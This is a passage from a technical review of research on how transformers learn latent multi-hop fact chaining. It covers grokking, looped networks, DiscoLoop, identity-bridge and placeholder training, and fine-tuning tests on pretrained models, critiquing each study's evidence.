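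Ye and colleagues call clustering necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. They have good evidence that it isn't sufficient. In a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in a small one trained on three-hop questions, cohesion levelled off early but accuracy rose much later, because the later layers still had to learn to use the clustered vectors. The evidence that clustering is necessary is weaker because it is mostly correlational. When they reduced the share of in-distribution facts from 80% to 50%, the out-of-distribution vectors didn't join the clusters and the model never reached the third stage. But changing the data could have affected clustering and generalisation separately. Scattering the vectors during training while leaving the data unchanged would be a more direct test.

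### Longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to three and four hops. They wrote the facts as short English sentences, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch. They used two datasets, one with 500 entities and 20 relations and the other with 250 entities and 10 relations. They counted a task as learned if accuracy on unseen questions exceeded 80%.

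| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set tested | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Small | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Small | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Large | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Large | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

On the large dataset, each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. Training on one million four-hop questions gave 6.3% accuracy, while two million gave 100%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. However, the share of all possible questions needed for training fell, because the number of possible questions grew even faster.

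The cause seems to be the number of relation combinations rather than the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the network learned to answer four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples.

The exact growth rate is uncertain because Yao and colleagues tested only three chain lengths and didn't look for the smallest sufficient two-hop training set. They also stopped training after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops on the large dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues' network needed about 700,000 steps at a ratio of 7.2. Some of the smaller training sets might have been enough with much longer training, so the numbers in the table are best read as the data needed to learn the task within a fixed training time.

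Yao and colleagues found the bridges in successive layers of the network trained on two million four-hop questions. They chose pairs of questions that differed in only one of the entities along the chain and swapped vectors between them. Swapping the first bridge had the largest effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later entities in deeper layers. These effects all occurred at the last token. The questions have the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", so the source comes after all the relations, and no earlier position can begin the chain.

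They also trained shallower networks on the small dataset, using the amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues say the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops. At a 90% threshold, two, three and four hops require three, four and five layers respectively, which fits a linear trend. At the 80% threshold they use elsewhere, three and four hops both require four layers. Deeper networks do better on longer chains in these runs, but three chain lengths are too few to establish that the relationship is linear.

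Their theoretical bound offers limited support. It applies to networks whose attention pattern doesn't depend on the source entity. Since the relations come first, the vectors at their positions can't depend on the source either. The final tokens can then receive only a limited number of bits about the relations from each attention head, and these bits have to identify the combined effect of all $k$ relations. For some sets of relations, the number of possible combined effects grows exponentially with $k$, which gives

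$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, $d$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision. With GPT-2's 12 heads and 768 dimensions and a precision of 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound demands a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. It shows that depth must eventually grow linearly if everything else stays fixed. It doesn't explain why four hops should take four or five layers, and it leaves open whether a network with source-dependent attention could find a shortcut like the logarithmic one for in-context chains.

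A curriculum considerably reduced the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues trained first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, keeping the total number of training steps the same. On the large dataset, this reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Including the 132,000 two- and three-hop questions, the total was less than an eighth of the original amount. But the number of examples needed still grew with the number of hops, from 40,000 for three-hop questions to 100,000 for four-hop ones.

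Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less than the curriculum. With the mixture, the model still needed two million questions to learn four hops on the large dataset. By contrast, Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can learn hidden permutations from a mixture of lengths. The order of training may matter more for an ordinary network with a limited number of steps. Activation patching at successive checkpoints supports this. Under the curriculum, the lookups formed one after another, each building on those already present, whereas without it, the first three appeared together around step 17,000.

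### Grokking and the circuit can come apart

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that grokking and a two-hop circuit do not always occur together. They studied looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers more than once and can eventually answer questions about out-of-distribution facts. With 18 two-hop examples for every atomic fact and no extra help, the network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. The bridge became readable on the out-of-distribution questions over the next 200,000 steps, but accuracy stabilised only after a million steps.

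He and colleagues then added two-hop training examples that used each of the relevant out-of-distribution facts in the position where the test would need it, and the long delay disappeared. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer on the test questions came with a readable bridge, as in the network that had grokked. So a network can apparently acquire the circuit without grokking. This conclusion seems well supported and fits the earlier finding that a high ratio almost removes the delay.

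The evidence for grokking without the circuit is weaker. When He and colleagues added examples only for the second hop, accuracy still rose late, but the logit lens didn't detect the bridge in the middle layers, a result they call "fake grokking". The bridge may have been present in a form the lens can't detect, as in the run without in-distribution atomic facts. Their claim that the grokked network and the one with extra examples reason in the same way is also weaker because it relies on the lens.

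For a second piece of evidence, they taught the networks 2,000 new facts and tested them on two-hop questions that combined new facts with old ones. A network with a readable bridge could immediately use a new fact in the first hop, but not in the second. The "fake grokked" network memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones in either position. The two kinds of network therefore differ in more than what the lens can read, but this doesn't show that the second kind works without a bridge. Patching bridge vectors between its questions, as Ye and colleagues did, could settle whether it does.

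### A delay instead of an early jump

These transitions differ from the jump in Guo and colleagues' network, which until then could only guess, even on its training prompts. Wang and colleagues' network already answered its training questions correctly when the delay began, so the later improvement was in its accuracy on unseen questions.

This difference probably explains much of the gap in speed. The gradient shrinks as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, so once a network has memorised its training set, its remaining errors barely change it, and most further change has to come from slower pressures such as weight decay.

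None of the in-context network's lookups helps on its own, whereas the stored-fact network learns its first lookup separately, from atomic facts, which is why the bridge is readable so early. Only the second lookup still has to form. In the causal measurements it strengthens smoothly over many thousands of steps, so this grokking has no obvious phase transition.

Whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights does not fully explain the contrast. Yao and colleagues' four-hop network, with its two million questions, developed several lookups at about the same time, somewhat as Guo and colleagues' network did. Wang and colleagues found almost no delay at a ratio of 18. Training an in-context network repeatedly on a small, fixed set of prompts would show whether memorisation alone can greatly delay its early jump.

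## Why the second hop fails on facts never chained in training

A network can correctly answer a question about each of two facts and still fail to chain them. In small standard transformers, this happens when the second fact appeared in training but never as part of a two-hop question. The second lookup takes place in the upper layers, which then have no copy of that fact. Researchers have fixed the failure by running the same layers twice and by changing the training data, but each fix has worked only under certain conditions.

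### Four kinds of test question

Suppose training includes two-hop questions that use the facts "Anna's manager is Ben" and "Ben works in Oslo". Both facts are then in-distribution. Training also includes "Carla's manager is Ben" and "Ben was born in Rome", but only as single facts, so these two are out-of-distribution. Together, the four facts give one test question of each kind:

| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Question | Answer |
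|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | in-distribution | in-distribution | Anna, manager, works in | Oslo |
| OI | out-of-distribution | in-distribution | Carla, manager, works in | Oslo |
| IO | in-distribution | out-of-distribution | Anna, manager, born in | Rome |
| OO | out-of-distribution | out-of-distribution | Carla, manager, born in | Rome |

For the II question to be a real test, training must have used its two facts in other questions but never in this combination.

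In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested all four kinds on an eight-layer network. They used the data design of the original grokking experiment, with 7.2 two-hop training questions per in-distribution fact. Over 3.5 million steps, the network reached perfect accuracy on II and later more than 80% on OI, but IO and OO stayed near zero. Ye and colleagues had found the same pattern.

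A network that can answer where Carla's manager works must have identified her manager, Ben. It can also answer where Ben was born when the question names him, but it can't retrieve his birthplace when it has to identify him from Carla first.

### Upper layers that only translate

Zhang and colleagues explain why training on single facts leaves no usable copy of those facts in the upper layers. The lower layers can answer "Ben, born in" on their own, so the upper layers only have to turn a vector for Rome into the output "Rome" and never have to look up a birthplace from a vector for Ben.

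They first tested whether the bridge vector caused the failure. In a two-hop question from the training set, they replaced the layer-5 bridge vector with one that a different atomic fact produces for the same bridge. If the two vectors are interchangeable, the answer should stay the same. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer, so the network couldn't rely on an answer it had already stored there. Early in training, the swap usually failed. It began to work with vectors from in-distribution facts as II accuracy rose, and later with vectors from out-of-distribution facts as OI accuracy rose. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network does use this vector. By the end of training, "Carla, manager" gave a usable vector for Ben, which leaves the second lookup as the likely cause of failure.

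Another test measured how much work the upper layers do. The researchers fitted a linear map from the vector at the relation in layer $\ell$ to the vector at the same position in the final layer $L$:

$$h^{L}_r \approx W h^{\ell}_r$$

For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 onwards, as expected if the upper layers only translate. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse. This difference is less informative than it looks, because at layer 5 the bridge is still one position away, so no function of the vector at the second relation alone, linear or not, could produce the answer.

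Blocking attention shows more directly that the model performs the same lookup in different layers for single facts and two-hop questions. The researchers blocked attention in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the relation from attending to the entity. Accuracy fell significantly when they blocked lower layers but only slightly when they blocked layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first. This had almost no effect in lower layers but brought accuracy close to zero in layers 6 to 8.

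In the strongest test, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers the missing facts. They collected the layer-5 vectors that two-hop training questions produce for each entity and each relation. They paired these vectors to represent the out-of-distribution facts, fed the pairs directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answers. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially within 7,750 steps. The added examples contained no two-hop questions, so the network must have combined its existing first lookup with the newly stored facts.

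The form of the vectors matters too. In a variant of this experiment, the researchers trained the upper four layers on ordinary token embeddings of the facts instead, and IO accuracy rose to almost 100%. But OI accuracy was only about 6%, compared with more than 80% under standard training, and OO accuracy was about 4%. The upper layers now had the facts but could no longer make good use of the bridge vectors from out-of-distribution first facts.

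### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer does not need a second copy of each fact. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their network the same weights as the lower four, so any fact the network can look up in the first pass is also available in the second. This works only if the second pass processes an internal vector for Ben much like the token "Ben".

They tested two architectures, each on symbolic data and on text that expresses facts from the Wikidata knowledge base:

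| Looped network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbolic | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama-style, symbolic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

These are large gains over a standard network, which scores about zero on IO and OO. The exact figures are less certain, because an appendix lists only 80% on OI and 60% on OO for the looped network, with no explanation of the difference. Looped networks with more layers did better on OO, so the two sets of figures may come from networks of different depths.

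OO accuracy is also lower than expected from the other columns. If the two hops failed independently, the Llama-style network would get about 82% of the symbolic OO questions right (0.99 × 0.83), but it gets 54%. A bridge vector that works for looking up a familiar second fact may not work for an unfamiliar one.

The Wikidata facts are real, but they are more densely connected than is typical of real data. The researchers started from 100 well-connected people and kept 7.2 two-hop training questions per in-distribution fact. They report a ratio of only about 0.5 in the graph behind one standard multi-hop dataset.

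Looping did make the internal vectors more like the network's inputs. The cosine similarity between the bridge vector after layer 4 and the bridge's embedding was 0.68 in the looped network and 0.35 in the standard one. Layers 1 and 5 share weights in the looped network, and comparing them gave 0.81 there and about 0 in the standard network.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, confirmed the main result on data of the same size. They passed the activations through a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network never learned to answer OO questions. With two passes it took about 7,000 epochs, or runs through the training data, and with four passes about 2,000. Four passes also took fewer hours of training than two, although each step required more computation. OO accuracy rose only after II accuracy was nearly perfect, so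 the looped network went through memorisation and II generalisation first.

The two groups disagree about why a standard network fails. Kohli and colleagues found that the bridge of an OO question became readable only from layer 7 of 8, perhaps too late for a second lookup. Zhang and colleagues found usable bridge vectors at layer 5. The findings may differ because Kohli and colleagues' standard network hadn't reached the later stage at which OI accuracy rises, but they didn't test OI questions, so we can't tell from their results. A late bridge and a missing second fact could also both contribute to the failure at that point in training.

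### More passes for longer chains

A looped network can also make extra passes when answering a question, without retraining. Kohli and colleagues used this to test the network on chains longer than any in training. Their data had 200 entities and 10 relations, and they added longer questions only once the network correctly answered 95% of unseen questions of the current length.

A network trained with eight passes through its four layers learned chains of up to 16 hops. Eight passes make 32 layers in all, or two per hop. With eight passes at test time, it struggled with longer chains, but with more passes it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. A network trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and extra passes at test time extended this to 17. Networks trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra passes.

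A network that trained with a varying number of passes, between two and eight, needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. This suggests that it had learned an operation it could repeat, rather than a separate solution for each length.

The right answer's lead over its closest competitor grows with extra passes, peaks and then shrinks, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains. Varying the number of passes during training slows the decline but doesn't remove it. The results also depend on the starting weights. When the output matrices started with ordinary random weights instead of zeros, five runs with five passes gave very different results, and one showed no benefit from extra passes.

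An earlier version of the data had made the networks look far more capable. After training on up to 40 hops, some networks did well even on 80 hops. Activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. This happens because several entities can lead to the same target, so long chains merge. By a rough calculation, if each relation sends 200 entities to random targets, a sequence of 60 relations leaves only six or seven possible end entities, whatever the source. Kohli and colleagues then made every relation a one-to-one reassignment, which keeps all 200 end entities possible.

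All these long chains use facts that also occurred in the shorter training chains, so the experiments don't show whether a network can chain out-of-distribution facts over many hops.

### A bridge in the wrong format

Plain looping did less well in *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A two-pass network trained on 10,000 atomic facts and 10,000 two-hop questions answered 71.1% of II questions but only 8.3% of OO questions.

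Fu and colleagues' test was harder because all its two-hop training questions came from one of two graphs, which had 500 entities each and shared relations but no entities. No entity in the other graph had therefore served as a bridge in training. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 5% of the facts were out-of-distribution, so a typical entity had served as a bridge many times through its other facts. This difference can't explain the weak II result, because II questions come from the graph used for two-hop training. Fu and colleagues also had only two training questions per in-distribution fact, compared with 7.2, which may account for part of the gap.

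The logit lens showed that the first pass had found the correct bridge, with a probability of essentially 1 on both II and OO questions. But the cosine similarity between the bridge vector and the bridge's embedding was only 0.33 on II and 0.27 on OO, well below the 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' more successful network. The second pass had learned its facts from clean embeddings, but here it received a vector that only partly resembled one.

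To test whether this mismatch caused the errors, Fu and colleagues changed one vector between the two passes and left the weights alone. They took the token that the logit lens favoured at the first relation and mixed its embedding $e$ into the vector $h$ there:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(e)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, OO accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, accuracy on both test sets approached 100%. This is strong causal evidence that the second pass could already look up the missing facts, but the format of the bridge prevented it from doing so. However, the intervention is close to writing the bridge into the prompt, which makes the second hop nearly a single-fact question.

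DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it adds an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities $p_v$ that the network would assign to each token $v$ at that position:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_v p_v e_v\Big)$$

The sum keeps the original vector $h$ and is smooth, so the whole network can train by gradient descent. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on II and OO, and accuracy on both rose sharply around epoch 500.

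Early in training, the output after one pass was already correct for nearly every two-hop training question, so the network had memorised the answers. When accuracy on unseen questions jumped, first-pass accuracy on the training questions fell sharply towards zero. The network had stopped storing whole answers and started computing the second hop in the second pass. The plain looped network went through the same change later and less sharply.

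DiscoLoop also reached about 95% on OO questions in simple English sentences. Evidence from ordinary language modelling is weaker, because Fu and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and tested them on seven general benchmarks, which don't isolate two-hop reasoning. The three models had 440 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 across the benchmarks, against 49.3 for plain looping.

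### Training on "B→B"

The identity bridge addresses the same mismatch through the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu added one example for each bridge, in which the network is given B and has to output B. The networks otherwise trained only on single facts, without any two-hop questions. In the simplest version of the task, with one relation for each hop, this was enough for nearly perfect two-hop accuracy.

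They explained the effect with a one-layer network that gives every token equal attention. Each input token contributes a fixed list of logits, and the network adds these lists. In a two-hop question, the first relation raises the logits of all bridges and the second raises those of all end entities. Only the source can raise the logit of one particular end entity above the others, so the question is why training on single facts would make A do this for C.

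A simplified version of the argument needs only four numbers. The rows below belong to A and B, and the columns show how strongly each favours B and C over other entities of the same kind:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ y & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The single facts A→B and B→C require the two ones. The number $y$ is B's preference for itself, and the two-hop question needs $x$ to be positive. Lin and colleagues use earlier results showing that gradient descent on this network favours a logit matrix with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is small when the rows of a matrix follow similar patterns. For $M$ it is

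$$\|M\|_* = \sqrt{2 + x^2 + y^2 + 2\,|1 - xy|}$$

Without the B→B example, $x = y = 0$ gives the smallest possible norm, 2, so there is no pressure to raise $x$ above zero. With the B→B example, B alone must favour B over C by a margin, which makes $y$ about 2. The norm is then 2.83 at $x = 0$ but falls to its minimum, 2.50, at $x = 0.5$. There, A's row is half of B's row, so A also has B's preference for C, although A and C never appeared together in training.

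The full proof covers one relation per hop and many entities, and it assumes that the optimal solution has a certain symmetric form. Under these conditions, the network answers every two-hop question correctly if it is trained with identity examples, and answers none correctly if it isn't.

This solution is a shortcut, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A points directly to C, so the network performs no second lookup. The shortcut should therefore fail when A leads to several end entities through different relations, because adding fixed lists can't express which end entity belongs to which relation. Accuracy did fall steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, both in the one-layer network and in 12-layer networks of the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma types. The similar decline suggests that the deeper networks use a similar shortcut but doesn't prove it. The benefit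 was also specific to each bridge. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. In these networks, the internal vectors for "A, relation" also moved towards those for B, which may mean the networks came closer to real chaining. The evidence for this is mostly a two-dimensional plot of a few examples.

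Looping and the identity bridge therefore solve different parts of the problem. Looping makes every stored fact available for the second lookup, but the networks described above still needed two-hop training questions, and the bridge vector could have the wrong format. Identity examples link B as an output to B as an input, but they don't add the facts missing from a standard network's upper layers. Training a plain looped network on identity examples would show whether those examples can replace DiscoLoop's correction.

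### Facts in the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a standard eight-layer network by showing it each atomic fact a second time with a placeholder token in front. In "placeholder, Ben, born in", the relation is in the same position as the second relation of a two-hop question. On a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, OO accuracy eventually reached 100%.

Three ablations show what the method needs:

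| Change to the training data | II accuracy | OO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only out-of-distribution facts appear with the placeholder | high | no generalisation |
| Only some out-of-distribution facts appear with it | high | partial |
| No two-hop questions | no generalisation | no generalisation |

The success is somewhat surprising if the upper layers only translate single facts. Ben is still a token in the new format, so the lower layers could look up his birthplace as before. A possible reason is that the upper layers already store the in-distribution facts for use in two-hop questions, and the network may reuse this second lookup for all facts that appear with the placeholder, including the out-of-distribution ones. That would explain why the method fails when the in-distribution facts don't appear in the same format. Venuto and Venuto suggest something similar but didn't examine the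 trained network. If the idea is right, blocking attention in the upper layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, should make accuracy on placeholder questions collapse.

On the larger dataset with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, OO accuracy improved but didn't reach 100% within the available training time. OO accuracy didn't improve at all when only some out-of-distribution facts had the placeholder. The method may need denser data or more training.

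Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples without any two-hop questions, and both II and OO accuracy stayed at zero. Their data had 20 relations that could occur in either hop, whereas Lin and colleagues used one second-hop relation and at most nine first-hop relations. The result is consistent with the decline that Lin and colleagues saw, but these differences mean it isn't a replication.

### People who never appear in a chain

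Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the same failure in ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch. For one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The other group appeared only in single facts, and their friends and enemies all came from that same group, so two-hop questions about them were OO questions.

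The researchers compared nine ways of adding to the training text, then fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the first group. The best of the nine models answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter correctly. For people who had never appeared in a chain, all nine models scored only 1% to 2%. Forgetting can't explain this, because one of the models still answered 97% of single-fact questions about these people. Results were much the same with a Llama-style model.

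Added statements that left out the friend's name gave 54% as sentences and 71% as structured triples, while those that named the friend gave only 2%, no better than single facts. When a statement names the friend, the model can learn each fact separately, but a statement without the name links the person directly to the friend's birthday.

That also makes the 76% hard to interpret. The test questions were new in fine-tuning, but the same two-hop facts may have appeared as statements in the earlier training text. The model could then recall them without finding the friend first. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% throughout, as one would expect if the model had stored two-hop answers. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that their models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of chaining facts.

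They conclude that a model can't chain facts about a person unless that person appeared in a chain during training. The evidence for this is clear for their standard models and nine kinds of text, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because DiscoLoop answered OO questions about entities that had never been part of a training chain.

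## Fine-tuning experiments on pretrained models

Experiments on small networks trained from scratch suggest how a language model might chain facts, but they can't show that it does. One way to find out is to fine-tune a pretrained model (train it further on a small dataset) under controlled conditions and test a prediction derived from the small network. The experimenter knows exactly which facts and prompts fine-tuning added, but not everything the model learned in pretraining. On two-hop prompts that supplied the facts in context, a thousand steps of fine-tuning were enough for a model that had been guessing to answer correctly. When pretrained models had to recall the facts from their weights, they could chain a new fact with one from pretraining, but not two new facts they had learned separately.

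### Language models on two-hop prompts

Guo and colleagues wrote six templates about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. The biology template, for example, puts species A in genus B and genus B in family C, then stops just before naming A's family. The researchers made up the names of places and species so that the model couldn't answer from memory, but they used ordinary first names and real languages. The premises came in random order, except that the first premise of a chain always preceded the second.

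Guo and colleagues then measured the probability that Llama2-7B, a base model from 2023, assigned to the right end entity as the next token. The model answered correctly when the prompt contained only one chain. Adding one distractor chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer, whatever the topic. With more distractors, the right end entity was about as probable as each of the wrong ones. They concluded that Llama2-7B guesses at random and is at the stage just before the jump.

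Sequential querying works with any number of distractor chains, so a model that learns it from prompts with one distractor should also handle several. To test this, Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, for 1,000 steps of four prompts, so each prompt was used about four times. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains, where guessing among the end entities would give 20%.

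Guo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B without fine-tuning them. With one distractor, all three behaved much like Llama2-7B. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the phase transition. A single checkpoint can't establish this, because a model that is partly right may have a method that works on only some prompts. OLMo's developers have released intermediate training checkpoints, so researchers could test whether its accuracy on these prompts ever jumps.

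### What success with five chains proves

The fine-tuned model can't be guessing, but the test doesn't show which mechanism it uses instead. In the double induction head mechanism, all the end entities collect their own sources in parallel, so extra chains don't interfere with it either. A model could also mark all the entities in a chain as belonging together, then choose the end entity with the same mark as the query. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, more than enough for any of these mechanisms.

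The wording of some templates also gives the model a cue that Guo and colleagues' small network didn't have. In the biology template, the word "family" comes just before every end entity and again at the end of the prompt. An ordinary induction head that matches this word would find all the end entities and none of the bridges. Llama2-7B could therefore divide its probability evenly without the cancellation between parents and children that the small network used. The family-relations templates lack this cue, because the same phrase comes before both bridges and end entities. Comparing the two kinds of template might show how much the cue matters.

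Guo and colleagues expected the model to switch mechanisms abruptly, but that part of their prediction also remains untested because they compared the model only before and after fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, they don't trace a circuit in any of the language models. Activation patching could help separate the candidate mechanisms in these models, as it could in the small network.

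*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ran a similar test on a somewhat newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The prompt contained one relevant chain and ten distractor chains, with all the facts in random order, and the model answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning. Accuracy above zero doesn't rule out guessing, though, because picking one of the eleven end entities at random would give the right answer 9% of the time.

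### Two invented facts

In their main experiments, which concern stored facts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in a certain city. For 450 of these chains, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, then asked them the two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

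All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was at chance. The researchers could also measure the loss for Llama and Qwen. It was about the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled between questions, so these models didn't give the right city a noticeably higher probability.

This failure fits the small-model results. None of the facts in the test questions had been part of a two-hop question in training, and small standard transformers also score near zero on such questions. The training data did little to encourage chaining either, because a model could memorise the answers instead. Each fact belonged to only one chain, so the 450 chains provided only 0.5 two-hop questions per fact, compared with 7.2 in the small-model experiment that showed grokking. Balesni and colleagues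 acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low, but point out that ordinary pretraining text may not have a high ratio either.

They then tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B. First, they trained layers 0–12 on the first facts and layers 12–24 on the second facts, so that the model would store them in the order it needed them. They reasoned that if each fact were stored at a random depth, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so storage order alone couldn't explain an accuracy near zero. After the staged training, the test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

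The second attempt added a loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge after layer 10, in a form that either could be read by the logit lens or resembled the bridge's embedding. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. It had apparently memorised which bridge belonged to which training question instead of learning to look it up.

### One document, or one familiar fact

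Two changes to the experiment did raise accuracy. The table compares all the conditions for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same document | above chance |
| The same, with facts about three other chains mixed in | lower, but above chance |
| The same, with facts about ten other chains mixed in | accuracy at chance, loss better than chance |
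| First fact invented, second known from pretraining | about 20% correct |

The result for shared documents is weak evidence of chaining. Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that when a document mentions the person and then the spouse's birthplace, the model can learn to predict the birthplace directly from the person, without using the bridge.

Such shortcuts are less likely when the second fact comes from pretraining. The researchers taught the model facts about invented people, such as where they were born or which programming language they liked best, and then asked two-hop questions about that country or language. They used 17 datasets, each with about 20 people, and 63 types of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

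Balesni and colleagues call this unequivocal evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. The evidence is strong, with the small reservation that a person's name might sometimes hint at a country. In one of their examples, a person with the Finnish surname Virtanen was born in Finland. But a name could hardly hint at the creator of someone's favourite programming language.

The gap between 65% and 20% also shows that a model can learn both facts and still fail to combine them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences after fine-tuning, from inert facts, which the model can only recall. Whether a fact was linearly readable before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall it. The paper studies statistical inferences rather than two-hop questions, so it offers only a possible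 explanation for the gap.

### A new fact in the first hop or the second

In the experiment with 17 datasets, the new fact always came first. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both orders on OLMo-7b. In one dataset, the model learned which city a person lives in and had to name the language spoken there. In the other, it learned the name of a city's mayor and had to name the mayor of the city with a certain landmark. For each dataset, the researchers randomly paired 20 names with 20 real cities, so a name gave no hint about the city.

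To find where the model stored and used a new fact, they compared its weights before and after fine-tuning. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, and let $C$ be one component, an attention head or MLP. If $C$ stores the new fact, giving it its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$ while all other weights stay the same should raise $R$:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

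Feng and colleagues call such components informative. A downstream component keeps its old weights $W_C$ but processes what the informative ones deliver. Its score measures how much $R$ rises if its output $y_C$ is what it would compute from the input $z'_C$ that it receives in the fine-tuned model:

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

An upstream component prepares the lookup, so its output should matter more for the answer once the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. The researchers estimated all three scores from gradients because intervening on each component separately would have taken too much computation.

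When the new fact came first, the informative components were mainly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream components were in late layers at the last token. When the new fact came second, the informative components were in the late layers at the last token. One would expect this layout if the model looks up the bridge first and uses it later.

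Gradient estimates can be wrong, so Feng and colleagues also intervened directly. They kept some layers at their pretrained weights during fine-tuning, or reset them afterwards. The table gives the mean rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 means that it always came first and guessing gives 9.5:

| Layers with pretrained weights | New first fact: recall | New first fact: two-hop | New second fact: recall | New second fact: two-hop |
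|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during fine-tuning | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model could learn the single facts perfectly in either group of layers, but could use them in a two-hop question only if they were stored at the right depth. When the new fact came second, freezing the first 24 layers even improved the answers, from 1.80 to 0.50. The model then had to store the whole fact in the last eight layers, where the second lookup could use it.

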